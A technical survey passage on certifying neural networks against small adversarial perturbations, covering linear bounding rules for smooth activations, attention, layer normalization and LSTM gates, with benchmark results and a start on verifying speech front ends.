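No simple formula gives d, so CROWN finds it by binary search. Each step draws the tangent at a trial point and checks its height at x = −1, where tanh equals −0.7616. The next trial point is further left if the tangent is at or above the curve there, and further right if it is below.

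| Trial point d | Slope of tangent | Height of tangent at x = −1 | High enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4200 | −0.0784 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.7864 | −0.7176 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.9400 | −0.9301 | No |
| 0.375 | 0.8716 | −0.8401 | No |
| 0.4375 | 0.8306 | −0.7824 | No |
| 0.46875 | 0.8089 | −0.7508 | Yes |

The search converges to d = 0.4583. A program that stops early has to return the smallest trial point that passed, because a tangent slightly further left would cut through the curve. The same search on the other side puts the lower line's point of contact at −0.7699. With the numbers rounded outward, the result is

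0.5816x − 0.1992 ≤ tanh x ≤ 0.8162x + 0.0547

The upper line is sound on both sides of zero. To the right, tanh is concave and lies below all its tangents. To the left, tanh is convex and lies below its chord from x = −1 to x = 0, and the upper line is above both ends of that chord. The same argument with the directions reversed shows that the lower line is sound.

These lines are much tighter at x = −1, where they are only 0.02 apart, than at x = 2, where the upper line reaches 1.69 while tanh is 0.96.

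CROWN then substitutes these lines backward through the network, as it does with ReLUs. Bounding the three smooth activations took about 20% longer than bounding ReLUs. For MNIST networks with three layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.026 with ReLU, 0.021 with sigmoid, 0.014 with arctan and 0.012 with tanh. The networks were trained separately, so the lower figure for tanh may come from a more sensitive network rather than from looser lines.

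### Choosing the slope for the whole network

Every tangent to tanh between d = 0.4583 and d = 2 is a valid upper line on [−1, 2]. Which one is best depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output. Here are two possible margins with the bounds that the two extreme tangents give:

| Margin | True minimum | Bound with tangent at 0.4583 | Bound with tangent at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
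| 1.2 − tanh x | 0.24 | −0.49 | 0.24 |
| x − tanh x + 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | −1.25 |

Each tangent gives the exact answer for one margin and proves nothing about the other. A rule that uses information from only one neuron at a time cannot distinguish these cases. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, therefore adjusts the points of contact by gradient steps to raise the lower bound on the final margin. Every setting it tries gives a valid bound.

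### GELU, Swish and a general recipe

Many recent networks use activations that are not S-shaped, such as GELU and Swish. Both resemble a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Swish multiplies x by sigmoid(x).

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for bounding GELU between two lines. If the input range includes zero, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is a tangent with an adjustable point of contact. On [−1, 2], for example, the chord is about 0.704x + 0.546, and the tangent at zero is 0.5x. If the input range lies on one side of zero, the rules for S-shaped functions apply.

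Deriving such rules one activation at a time is slow. A verifier without a rule for Swish has to treat it as the product of x and sigmoid(x), and the resulting bounds may not account for both factors depending on the same x. For x in [−1, 1], Swish never falls below −0.27, but bounding x and sigmoid(x) separately gives a lower bound of −0.73.

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, avoid both problems with a method they call SLiR. It picks any slope m and shifts the line up just far enough to clear the function f:

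b(m) = max { f(x) − mx : ℓ ≤ x ≤ u }

For a given slope m, the upper line is mx + b(m), where b(m) is the maximum of f(x) − mx over the input range. Using the minimum instead gives the lower line. The maximum and minimum can occur only at an end of the range or where f has slope m. For tanh on [−1, 2] with m = 0.5, those points are −1, 2 and ±0.8814. Evaluating tanh(x) − 0.5x at all four shows that tanh(x) lies between 0.5x − 0.2665 and 0.5x + 0.2665 on this range.

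GELU and Swish have no convenient formula for the points with a given slope. For these, SLiR uses a limit on how steep the activation can be to build two piecewise linear functions, one provably above the activation and one provably below it. It builds them once, before it starts adjusting slopes, and finding b(m) then only requires checking the ends of the pieces. SLiR also limits m to useful values. For the upper line in the tanh example, these run from 0.0707 to 0.8162, the slopes of the two extreme tangents. Any other slope gives a line that is worse across the whole range.

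Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on convolutional networks, using 100 images per network and a perturbation budget of 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. LiSHT in the table is the function x·tanh(x). The three older methods do not adjust their slopes.

| Activation and dataset | Images PGD could not break | Certified by α-CROWN | Certified by best of three older methods | Certified by SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
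| GELU, MNIST | 92 | 70 | 73 | 75 |
| Swish, MNIST | 86 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| LiSHT, MNIST | 95 | 9 | 11 | 86 |
| GELU, CIFAR-10 | 60 | 14 | 20 | 21 |
| Swish, CIFAR-10 | 61 | 5 | 24 | 23 |
| LiSHT, CIFAR-10 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SLiR's headline gain of 7.8 times is for LiSHT on MNIST, where it certified 86 images and the best earlier method certified 11. The gains are much smaller for the activations that matter for speech. On Swish, SLiR does far better than α-CROWN but no better than the best older method, so most of the improvement over α-CROWN seems to come from bounding Swish as a single function. On fully connected MNIST networks, SLiR and α-CROWN both certified 33 images with sigmoid, while with tanh SLiR certified 21 and α-CROWN 20. SLiR's main advantage may be convenience, since the activations that both tools support take 154 lines of code in SLiR and 1,340 in α-CROWN.

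On CIFAR-10, even with better bounding lines, SLiR certified only about a third of the images that PGD could not break for the GELU and Swish networks. The rest were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

### Splitting a curve

Branch and bound works well on ReLUs because splitting the input range at zero makes the function linear on each half. Tanh stays nonlinear after any split, but each split narrows the input range, so the bounding lines can be closer together. In the tanh example, the lines are up to 0.72 apart before splitting. After a split at zero, parallel lines 0.08 apart enclose the left part, and lines 0.28 apart enclose the right.

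Zero is not always the best place to split a smooth function. Before verification starts, Shi and colleagues build a table that gives, for each of many possible input ranges, the splitting point that leaves the least area between the bounding lines. To choose which neuron to split, they reuse stored linear bounds to estimate how much each split would raise the final margin.

They tested this on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation budget of 1/255. For each network, they took 100 images that basic CROWN could not certify and for which PGD could not find an adversarial example.

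| Activation | Layers × neurons | Certified without splitting | Certified with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh | 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh | 6 × 100 | 6 | 10 |
| GELU | 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU | 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 |

Splitting roughly doubled the number of certificates for the smallest networks. It helped much less with two more layers of tanh or with wider GELU layers.

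### Products and gated linear units

A gated linear unit computes a·sigmoid(b), where a and b are two different linear functions of its input. The Conformer, a widely used speech encoder that combines convolutions with attention, contains these units as well as Swish. An attacker can change a and b together, so the verifier needs to bound a product of two perturbed quantities. (The gates of an LSTM raise the same problem.)

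Suppose x lies between x₁ and x₂, and y lies between y₁ and y₂. Then (x − x₁)(y − y₁) is never negative, and multiplying it out gives a lower bound on xy that is linear in x and y. The other three combinations of limits give another lower bound and two upper bounds:

xy ≥ y₁x + x₁y − x₁y₁

xy ≥ y₂x + x₂y − x₂y₂

xy ≤ y₂x + x₁y − x₁y₂

xy ≤ y₁x + x₂y − x₂y₁

Each bound is a plane that is exact along two edges of the rectangle of possible values. Its error is largest at the corner where the other two edges meet, and equals the product of the two widths there. The error is at most 0.01 if both ranges are 0.1 wide, but can reach 4 if both are 2 wide. The bounds on products are therefore tight under small perturbations but become very loose once the ranges have grown over several layers.

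Averaging the two lower planes with any weights also gives a valid lower bound, and averaging the two upper planes gives a valid upper bound. Shi and colleagues adjust the weights by gradient steps, as α-CROWN adjusts tangents.

### Attention

In a Transformer encoder, an attention layer computes three vectors for each audio frame, called the query, the key and the value. The score between two frames is the dot product of one frame's query and the other's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns each frame's scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

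wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The layer's output for the frame is the average of all the values, weighted by these weights. The layer therefore multiplies perturbed quantities together twice, first queries with keys and then weights with values. With 250 frames and vectors of 64 numbers, the scores alone require four million products per attention head.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the bounds on these products. If L₁ and L₂ are the two lower planes, the better one at each point is

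max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + max(L₂ − L₁, 0)

The last term is a ReLU, so existing methods can bound it from below by α(L₂ − L₁), with α between 0 and 1. The result is the same weighted average of planes that Shi and colleagues had used in 2024. Liu and colleagues compare their method only with CrownBaF, an older transformer verifier that uses one fixed plane.

Softmax bounds are loose for a different reason, because bounding each weight separately ignores the fact that the weights sum to 1. If three frames have scores between −0.5 and 0.5, each weight can range from 0.155 to 0.576. When all three values equal 1, the true average is always 1, but separate bounds on the weights allow anything from 0.47 to 1.73. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) replaces the weight with the widest range by 1 minus the sum of the others, which makes both bounds on the average exactly 1 in this example.

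Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve a related problem by finding the exact maximum or minimum of the weighted average when each score lies in a known range and the values are fixed. Raising a frame's score moves the average toward that frame's value, so the average is largest when every frame with a value above it has its highest score and every other frame has its lowest. After sorting the frames by value, a program has to check only about as many cases as there are frames. If the three values are 1, 0 and −1, the exact maximum is 0.36, while separate bounds on the weights give 0.42.

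Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that their bound is the tightest sound bound possible from the score ranges alone. A tighter one would require information about how the scores depend on one another or on the values. Their bound raised the share of certified images for attention models on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. Batch normalization can use stored statistics after training, but layer normalization computes new ones from every input, so an attacker can change the mean and standard deviation by changing the input. The verifier therefore has to bound squares, a square root and a division.

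Division by the standard deviation is the hardest of these steps to bound tightly. Suppose a vector has two entries, one between 0.5 and 1.5 and the other between −1.5 and −0.5. The larger entry's distance from the mean always equals the standard deviation, so its normalized value is exactly 1. If the two quantities are bounded separately, each ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, and their ratio can be anything from 0.33 to 3. If the standard deviation's lower bound is zero, the ratio has no upper bound.

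*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves how edits to a network affect its behavior. Its exact solver cannot represent softmax or layer normalization, because exponentials and divisions fall outside linear arithmetic, so for a standard transformer it uses CROWN's relaxed bounds instead.

### Transformers certified so far

Three sets of experiments give an idea of the models and perturbations that verifiers can handle.

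| Source | Model | Perturbation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Vision transformers with 1 or 2 layers | All pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, ε = 1/255 | 73% to 90% of difficult images certified |
| Shao and colleagues | Reader of text in photographs, 5 layers, about 700,000 parameters | All pixels, ε = 0.005 | 41% to 74.5% of correctly read images certified, depending on the dataset |
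| Liu and colleagues | Text classifiers with 1 to 6 layers of width 512, and TinyBERT with 4 layers | One word's vector, ℓ1 norm | Largest certified budget up to 3.6 times CrownBaF's |

Shi and colleagues certified at most 15% of the difficult images without branch and bound. When they split only the ReLUs in their vision transformers, they certified 47, 70, 63 and 55 images, compared with 49, 72, 65 and 56 when they could split any operation. So most of the looseness that splitting could remove came from the ReLU layers. The attention bounds may have been fairly tight at this small budget, or splitting may be a poor way to improve them.

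Shao and colleagues could certify their transformer on far fewer images as the perturbation budget ε grew. They certified at least 95.5% of images on every dataset at ε = 0.001, but only 11.5% to 41.5% at ε = 0.01. They did not try to certify the published pre-trained versions of the model, which they considered too large.

The six-layer text classifier is the closest in size to a speech encoder. It has the same depth, width and number of attention heads as the encoder of Whisper base, one of OpenAI's smaller speech recognizers. However, the classifier's normalization layers leave out the division by the standard deviation, and the attacker may change only one word. In the first layer, the attention scores between all the other words are therefore constant, whereas an attacker who can alter every audio sample can change every score. The improvement over CrownBaF was almost zero for one-layer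 models and largest for six-layer models.

Another approach is to redesign the network so that it needs no relaxation. *LipShiFT* (2025) modifies a vision transformer so that, as in SortNet, there is a small, computable limit on how fast its output can change with its input. According to the paper, formal verification of vision transformers is far behind that of convolutional networks.

### What remains of the objection about activations

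"Different activations" were already not an obstacle in principle when Olivier and Raj wrote in 2021, three years after CROWN. Every component discussed here now has a sound bounding rule. As Wong and colleagues pointed out in 2018, the strength of the final bound depends entirely on how tight the individual rules are.

Loose bounds are still a problem, but the choice of activation explains only part of it. Certificates also became rarer with more layers and larger perturbation budgets. Training matters too. Both groups that certified vision transformers used adversarial training, which leaves ReLU networks much harder to certify than training on the bound itself. Their results therefore probably understate what relaxation could prove about a transformer trained on the bound, though such training would probably also lower its accuracy.

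## Why are recurrent networks harder to bound?

A recurrent network applies the same layer to each frame of its input and carries a memory from one frame to the next. It is harder to bound than a feedforward network because looseness in the bounds at an early frame passes through every later one. At every step, the most common design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), also multiplies together quantities that the attacker can change. Linear bounds for LSTMs have existed since 2019, and researchers have trained networks using such bounds, though mostly on short sequences.

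### The LSTM update

The simplest recurrent network, the vanilla RNN, keeps one vector of memory, the hidden state h. At step t, it combines the new frame xₜ with the previous hidden state:

hₜ = tanh(W_h hₜ₋₁ + W_x xₜ + b)

Tanh is the only nonlinearity here, so a verifier can use the same bounding lines as in a feedforward network.

An LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state c, which helps it retain information for longer. It first computes four linear functions of the new frame and the previous hidden state:

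fₜ = W_f [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_f

iₜ = W_i [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_i

oₜ = W_o [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_o

gₜ = W_g [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_g

It then updates both states, multiplying vectors entry by entry:

cₜ = σ(fₜ) · cₜ₋₁ + σ(iₜ) · tanh(gₜ)

hₜ = σ(oₜ) · tanh(cₜ)

The sigmoid σ gives numbers between 0 and 1, which act as gates. The forget gate σ(fₜ) sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate σ(iₜ) sets how much new information enters, and the output gate σ(oₜ) sets how much of the cell state reaches the hidden state.

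Linear bounds pass through the four linear functions without loss. The products σ(x)·y and σ(x)·tanh(y) are harder to bound. Each is a surface over two variables, neither convex nor concave, that a verifier has to enclose between two planes. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* that there is no closed-form solution for the best planes.

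A simple alternative is to bound σ and tanh with lines and then bound the product of the results, but the errors from each stage add up. When x and y both lie between −1 and 1, planes fitted to the whole surface of σ(x)·tanh(y) bound it to within 0.182 of 0.381y. Bounding in stages gives the same slope but a distance of 0.217, about a fifth more. An LSTM computes such products for every hidden unit at every step.

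### How errors grow over time

A verifier can apply feedforward methods to a recurrent network by unrolling it into one copy of the layer for each frame. The unrolled network is as deep as the sequence is long, and a new input enters at every layer. At 100 frames per second, ten seconds of speech gives 1,000 layers.

The effect of this depth depends heavily on the bounding method. Consider a recurrence with no nonlinearity at all, which rotates a state with two entries by 45 degrees at each step:

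a′ = (a − b)/√2

b′ = (a + b)/√2

Suppose each step only rotates a two-entry state by 45 degrees, and the attacker can shift each entry of the starting state by up to r. Interval bounds treat the two entries as unrelated, so after one step they allow each entry to deviate by r/√2 + r/√2 = √2·r in either direction. After 20 steps, they allow a deviation of 1,024r. But 20 steps make two and a half full turns, which reverses the sign of each entry, so each is still within r of its unperturbed value. Linear bound propagation combines the 20 rotations before taking absolute values, which gives the exact bound of r.

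Someone attacking a speech input can also change every later frame. If the attacker can shift both entries by up to ε at each of the 20 steps, the largest possible shift is about 24ε. Linear bound propagation again gives this value exactly, while interval bounds give about 2,470ε.

In a recurrent network, linear bounds lose precision only at the nonlinearities, but the looseness accumulates across time steps as it does across layers in a feedforward network. The computed bounds can therefore keep widening even when the network's actual sensitivity to early frames fades.

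Ryou and colleagues' experiments suggest how quickly this happens. They cut MNIST images into slices and fed the slices to an LSTM one at a time. When every pixel could change by 0.01, their verifier, PROVER, certified 91% of correctly classified images with four slices and 63% with seven. Both networks had 32 hidden units and about 96% accuracy, and the attacker could change the same 784 pixels. Ryou and colleagues trained the networks separately, however, so other differences between the networks may explain some of the gap.

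### Carrying linear bounds back through time

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, extended linear bounds to vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are a simpler relative of the LSTM. Their method uses the same backward substitution as CROWN, one time step at a time. Each substitution leaves a linear expression in the frames covered so far and the previous hidden state, until the method reaches the first frame. For the margin, the result has the form

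margin ≥ s₁·x₁ + s₂·x₂ + … + s_T·x_T + constant

where sₜ holds the slopes for frame t. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change every frame lowers the right-hand side by at most ε(‖s₁‖₁ + … + ‖s_T‖₁). If the attacker can change only frame t, the loss is at most ε‖sₜ‖₁.

Finding the ranges that enter each step requires a separate substitution back to the first frame, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the sequence length. Seven frames require 28 single-step substitutions for each hidden unit, while 1,000 frames require about 500,000.

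POPQORN searches for each plane for an LSTM's gates by gradient descent, which is slow and not guaranteed to find the best plane. When other researchers later ran it on an LSTM with seven frames and 32 hidden units, it took an average of about 25 hours. On an LSTM that classified text, it took more than 24 hours to certify a single word.

### Formulas for the gates

Those timings come from *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021), which replaced the search with formulas. It divides the possible ranges of x and y into nine cases according to their signs and derives a pair of parallel planes around σ(x)·tanh(y) for each case. Three more cases cover σ(x)·y.

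Their method propagates zonotopes forward through the network. A zonotope expresses every value as a center plus multiples of shared error terms, each between −1 and 1. For example, if a = 1 + 0.5e and b = 2 + 0.5e, then b − a is exactly 1, whereas separate intervals for a and b would show only that it lies between 0 and 2. Linear operations are exact, and each nonlinearity adds a new error term to cover the gap between its planes.

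Du and colleagues compared the methods on LSTMs with 32 hidden units that read handwritten digits. The table gives the largest budget each method could certify when the attacker may change only one frame, with the running time in brackets. Both figures are averages. "Staged" is a simpler version of their method that bounds σ, tanh and the product one after another.

| Frames | POPQORN | Staged | Cert-RNN |
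|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 (47 min) | 0.0132 (0.9 min) | 0.0187 (2.7 min) |
| 2 | 0.0147 (150 min) | 0.0132 (2.5 min) | 0.0176 (8.4 min) |
| 4 | 0.0093 (552 min) | 0.0071 (7.6 min) | 0.0095 (29 min) |
| 7 | 0.0054 (1,523 min) | 0.0031 (21 min) | 0.0056 (91 min) |

The staged version certifies the smallest budgets at every length, and with seven frames its budget is little more than half of Cert-RNN's. Cert-RNN's lead over POPQORN shrinks from 23% with one frame to 4% with seven, so for longer sequences its main advantage is speed. Du and colleagues emphasize a bound 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's, but that result is for a vanilla RNN with two frames. They attribute their advantage to tracking how values depend on one another, and say that POPQORN loses this information because it uses interval arithmetic. But Ko and colleagues' derivation of POPQORN substitutes linear functions back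 to the input, so this explanation seems at best incomplete.

The multiplications in an LSTM seem to make the bounds less precise. On three text classification tasks, Cert-RNN certified much smaller perturbation budgets for LSTMs than for vanilla RNNs: 0.0080 against 0.0207 for movie reviews, 0.0117 against 0.0332 for toxic comments and 0.0097 against 0.0361 for malicious web addresses. Du and colleagues suspect that each step amplifies the error from the multiplications. The experiment did not measure the LSTMs' true robustness, so they may also have been more sensitive to perturbations.

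### Fitting a plane to sampled points

PROVER finds its planes by linear programming. To bound a surface from below, it picks 100 random points in the rectangle of possible values and finds the plane Ax + By + C with the smallest total gap below the surface at those points, without rising above the surface at any of them. The plane may still rise above the surface between the points, so PROVER finds the greatest height by which it does so and lowers the plane by that amount. The result is a sound lower bound over the whole rectangle.

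This last step is exact. The greatest violation must occur at a corner of the rectangle, at one of a few points on its edges, or at an interior point where the plane and the surface have the same slopes. For σ(x)·tanh(y), the interior points satisfy a fourth-degree equation in s = σ(x):

s⁴ − (2 + B)s³ + (1 + 2B)s² − Bs − A² = 0

For σ(x)·y, only the corners and edges matter. As the number of sampled points grows, the plane approaches the one with the least volume between it and the surface.

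Ryou and colleagues illustrate the method with a single LSTM step. The input x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, and there are two hidden units. All the gates of the first unit receive x, and all those of the second receive 0.5x + 1. The cell state starts at zero, so

c = σ(i)·tanh(g) and h = σ(o)·tanh(c)

The correct class is the second, so the margin is h₂ − h₁, where the subscripts now number the units. Its true minimum is about 0.10, at x = 1.2. For h₂, the linear program gives the lower plane

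h₂ ≥ 0.04o₂ + 0.46c₂ + 0.01

(The paper gives the range of c₂ as −0.79 to 0.62, which must be a misprint, since c₂ runs from 0.23 to 0.77.) With similar planes for the other products, substituting back to x shows only that the margin is at least −0.11. The network is safe, but this bound doesn't prove it because it allows a negative margin.

PROVER then looks for planes that suit the margin better. It divides the rectangle along its two diagonals into four triangles and repeats the linear program with points sampled from each triangle, still requiring every plane to be sound over the whole rectangle. With the original plane, this gives five candidates. In the example, the five candidates for h₂ include only two different planes, the one above and

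h₂ ≥ 0.13o₂ + 0.63c₂ − 0.17

The first plane is almost exact at x = −1.2, but at x = 1.2 it gives 0.43, where h₂ is 0.54. The second plane gives 0.52 at x = 1.2 but is much looser at x = −1.2. Since the margin is smallest at x = 1.2, the second plane is more useful for this proof.

PROVER averages the candidates and adjusts the weights by gradient steps to raise the lower bound on the margin, as Shi and colleagues later did for products. Here it puts a weight of 0.31 on the first plane and 0.69 on the second, which gives

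h₂ ≥ 0.10o₂ + 0.58c₂ − 0.11

After similar adjustments to the other bounds, the proved margin is 0.01, and the network is certified.

Combining planes helps most in networks with several layers. For MNIST images in four slices, with a budget of 0.01, the results were:

| LSTM layers | Certified with one plane | Certified with learned combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 91% |
| 2 | 73% | 92% |
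| 3 | 65% | 95% |

For networks with two layers and a perturbation budget of 0.013, using one plane certified 39% of images, while using learned combinations of planes certified 89%. Ryou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks give the optimizer more weights to adjust. Long sequences remained a problem even with learned combinations, which certified 63% of images at seven slices.

PROVER was faster than POPQORN and certified larger perturbations on a seven-slice MNIST network. For perturbations to the first slice, which pass through every step, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, while PROVER took 65 seconds with one plane and 348 with learned combinations. The comparison used only ten images because POPQORN was so slow. Ryou and colleagues also ran PROVER on an LSTM with four layers of 256 units that recognized six activities from motion-sensor readings. Learned combinations again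 certified more inputs at every perturbation budget.

### Flatter planes

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepPrism, a verifier that chooses upper and lower planes so that the solid between them has a small volume and a small surface area. The volume is the area of the rectangle multiplied by the distance between the planes at its center. Using the surface area itself would make the problem nonlinear, so DeepPrism instead uses the difference in height between each plane's corners and its center, which in practice penalizes steep planes.

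PROVER computes the two planes separately, whereas DeepPrism computes both in one linear program. Lin and colleagues argue that PROVER loses accuracy this way, but each plane in their program has its own constraints and its own terms in the objective, so solving for them separately would give the same result. They also note that PROVER's objective approaches their volume term as the number of sampled points grows, so the main new ingredient is the penalty on steepness. It may help because, with smaller slopes, substitution carries less of the looseness from earlier steps into the final bound.

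The improvement is large when each verifier uses one pair of planes per product. This table gives the percentage of MNIST images certified at a budget of 0.012. It includes RNN-Guard, a 2023 method that uses zonotopes.

| Slices | Hidden units | Layers | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
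| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

On movie reviews, DeepPrism certified 84% at a budget of 0.05, compared with 77% for PROVER, but at 0.09 the two were almost equal, at 28% and 27%.

DeepPrism has almost no advantage over PROVER when both verifiers learn combinations of planes. Dividing the rectangle more finely has a bigger effect. For the two-layer network with four slices, DeepPrism certified 20% of images at a budget of 0.02 with PROVER's four triangles and 64% with 16 small rectangles. The time rose from 22 to 38 seconds.

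### Limiting how fast the output can change

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, take a different approach that does not need a new calculation for every input. They bound the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which

‖F(v) − F(v′)‖₂ ≤ L·‖v − v′‖₂

holds for any two inputs v and v′. Here v contains all the frames and the initial hidden state.

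The slope between any two points on the graph of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so if the input changes by p and the output by q, then q(p − q) ≥ 0. Hamelbeck and Schiffer write one such inequality for every hidden unit at every step and give each a nonnegative weight. They then look for the smallest L² for which the weighted inequalities together imply the Lipschitz condition. This is a semidefinite program, so a standard solver can find its global minimum.

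The certificate covers vanilla RNNs whose activations act on one value at a time and have bounded slopes, but not LSTMs, because their gates multiply two changing quantities. The network also has to be stable, or L may grow without limit as the sequence gets longer. Hamelbeck and Schiffer ensure stability by training the recurrent weight matrix W_h to shrink every vector, so the effect of a perturbation fades with time.

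They tested 100 such networks, trained to predict the water levels in three connected tanks. For a single step, the certified bound was less than 1% above the largest sensitivity that a gradient-based search could find. For sequences of up to 100 steps, the gap settled at about 30%. So the bound does not have to get looser without limit in a recurrent network trained to be stable. It is unclear whether the same holds for speech, because a speech recognizer may need to remember more than a tank model does.

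The semidefinite program's matrix has a row for every input and hidden value at every time step. A vanilla RNN with 80 features per frame and 500 hidden units would need about 580,000 rows for 1,000 frames, far too many for a standard solver.

### Attacks on every frame

Ko et al. and Du et al. mostly certified networks against changes to one frame. This makes some sense for text, where an attacker may want to change as few words as possible, but an attacker on speech can change the whole recording. In *RNN-Guard*, Zhang, Du et al. (2023) point out that a network can resist every attack on a single frame and still fail when small changes to several frames combine. A network that resists attacks on multiple frames also resists attacks on one, since those are a special case.

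Certified perturbation budgets are smaller when an attacker can perturb every frame instead of one. For a vanilla RNN with 14 frames and 32 hidden units, Cert-RNN's average certified budget fell from 0.0270 with one frame perturbed to 0.0127 with all 14.

Larger perturbations also widen the range of inputs to each nonlinearity, which makes zonotopes less precise. On the range from −1 to 2, for instance, the two parallel lines around tanh allow outputs from −0.78 to 1.35, although tanh stays between −0.76 and 0.96. RNN-Guard therefore also keeps a box with the true limits and uses whichever limit is tighter. The combination, called InterZono, raised the share of movie reviews certified for one LSTM from 6.80% to 14.81% without increasing running time. For a GRU of the same size, the share rose only from 17.38% to 17.83%.

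Zhang and colleagues describe RNN-Guard as the first certified defense against attacks on multiple frames. Ryou and colleagues had already certified images against changes to every pixel, so RNN-Guard's more important contribution is probably its training method.

### Training recurrent networks on the bound

Wong and Kolter's central idea, training on the bound, carries over to recurrent networks with little change. Du and colleagues tried it on vanilla RNNs, where their Cert-RNN bounds gave modest gains over interval bounds. For malicious web addresses, the average certified budget was 0.0361 after ordinary training, 0.0702 after training with interval bounds and 0.0730 after training with Cert-RNN bounds.

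RNN-Guard extended such training to LSTMs and GRUs and to attacks on every frame. It passes the InterZono set through the network, computes the worst loss over the set of possible outputs, and combines it with the ordinary loss. The table shows the share of test texts that were correctly classified and certified. The attacker could shift every number in every word's vector by 0.05 for toxic comments and by 0.03 for the other datasets.

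| Dataset | Network | PGD adversarial training | Training on POPQORN's bounds | RNN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Vanilla, 32 units | 49.82% | 0.02% | 65.29% |
| Movie reviews | LSTM, 32 units | 0.65% | 0.97% | 65.29% |
| Toxic comments | Vanilla, 32 units | 38.44% | 0.51% | 76.41% |
| Yelp reviews | LSTM, 32 units | 29.58% | 0.01% | 66.39% |
| Yelp reviews | GRU, 64 units | 0.00% | 0.00% | 67.65% |

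Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, RNN-Guard led the best other method by 15.47 to 67.65 percentage points. Training on Cert-RNN's bounds either certified less than 1% of texts or ran out of time or memory.

These gains arise partly because Zhang and colleagues certified every network with RNN-Guard's own bound, which favors networks trained with it. The near-zero scores for adversarially trained networks therefore do not mean that attacks on them would succeed.

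The certified accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because each task has only two classes. A network that assigns every input to the same class is perfectly robust, so its certified accuracy equals that class's share of the test set. In Du and colleagues' version of the movie review dataset, 62% of the test reviews are positive. If Zhang and colleagues used the same split, a network that always predicted "positive" would have a certified accuracy only about three percentage points below RNN-Guard's. The result for toxic comments is more convincing, because the two classes are equally common and RNN-Guard's certified accuracy is more than 76%.

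With this training, gated networks no longer certify less well than vanilla ones. On movie reviews, RNN-Guard's six networks, which included vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs, all had certified accuracies between 63.85% and 65.29%. But these reviews average only about 22 words, and at 100 frames per second, 22 steps cover less than a quarter of a second of speech.

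## What has been proved about networks that classify speech?

Researchers have proved that small LSTMs give the right label to many recordings of a single spoken digit or word even if an attacker changes the waveform very slightly. These proofs cover every step from the waveform to the label, including the signal processing before the network. However, the perturbations they cover are far smaller than those in published attacks on speech recognizers, and some are too small to change a 16-bit audio file.

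### From the waveform to the network's input

An image classifier usually receives the pixels themselves. A speech network usually receives features that a fixed program, the front end, computes from the waveform. Since the attacker changes the waveform, a verifier has to carry its bounds through the front end first. Ryou and colleagues describe PROVER as the first verifier to do this for realistic recurrent speech classifiers. Their front end cuts the recording into frames and processes each one in six steps:

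1. Pre-emphasis subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, which weakens low frequencies relative to high ones.
2. Windowing multiplies the frame by a bell-shaped curve so that it fades out at both ends.
3. The Fourier transform computes two weighted sums of the samples for each frequency, a real part and an imaginary part.
4. Squaring both parts and adding the squares gives the energy at that frequency.
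5. Each mel filter takes a weighted sum of the energies at neighboring frequencies. The filters' spacing roughly follows human hearing.
6. The logarithm compresses the filter outputs, because they vary over a huge range.

The first three steps are linear, so one matrix M₁ can represent all of them. A second matrix M₂ adds the squares and applies the mel filters. For a frame s, the whole front end is then

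features = log( M₂ · (M₁s)² )

where the square and the logarithm apply to each entry separately. Linear bounds pass through both matrices without loss, and only the square and the logarithm need relaxations.

A frame of 256 samples gives about 256 numbers to square, so a recording with 15 frames has about 3,800 squares to bound. The two LSTM layers in Ryou and colleagues' digit classifier compute about 2,900 gate products over the same frames.

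### Bounding the square and the logarithm

Suppose a Fourier value x lies between ℓ and u. The square is convex, so the upper line is the chord and the lower line is a tangent. PROVER normally uses the tangent at the midpoint, which is parallel to the chord:

(u + ℓ)x − ((u + ℓ)/2)² ≤ x² ≤ (u + ℓ)x − uℓ

The lines are (u − ℓ)²/4 apart everywhere. For x between 1 and 3, they are 4x − 4 and 4x − 3.

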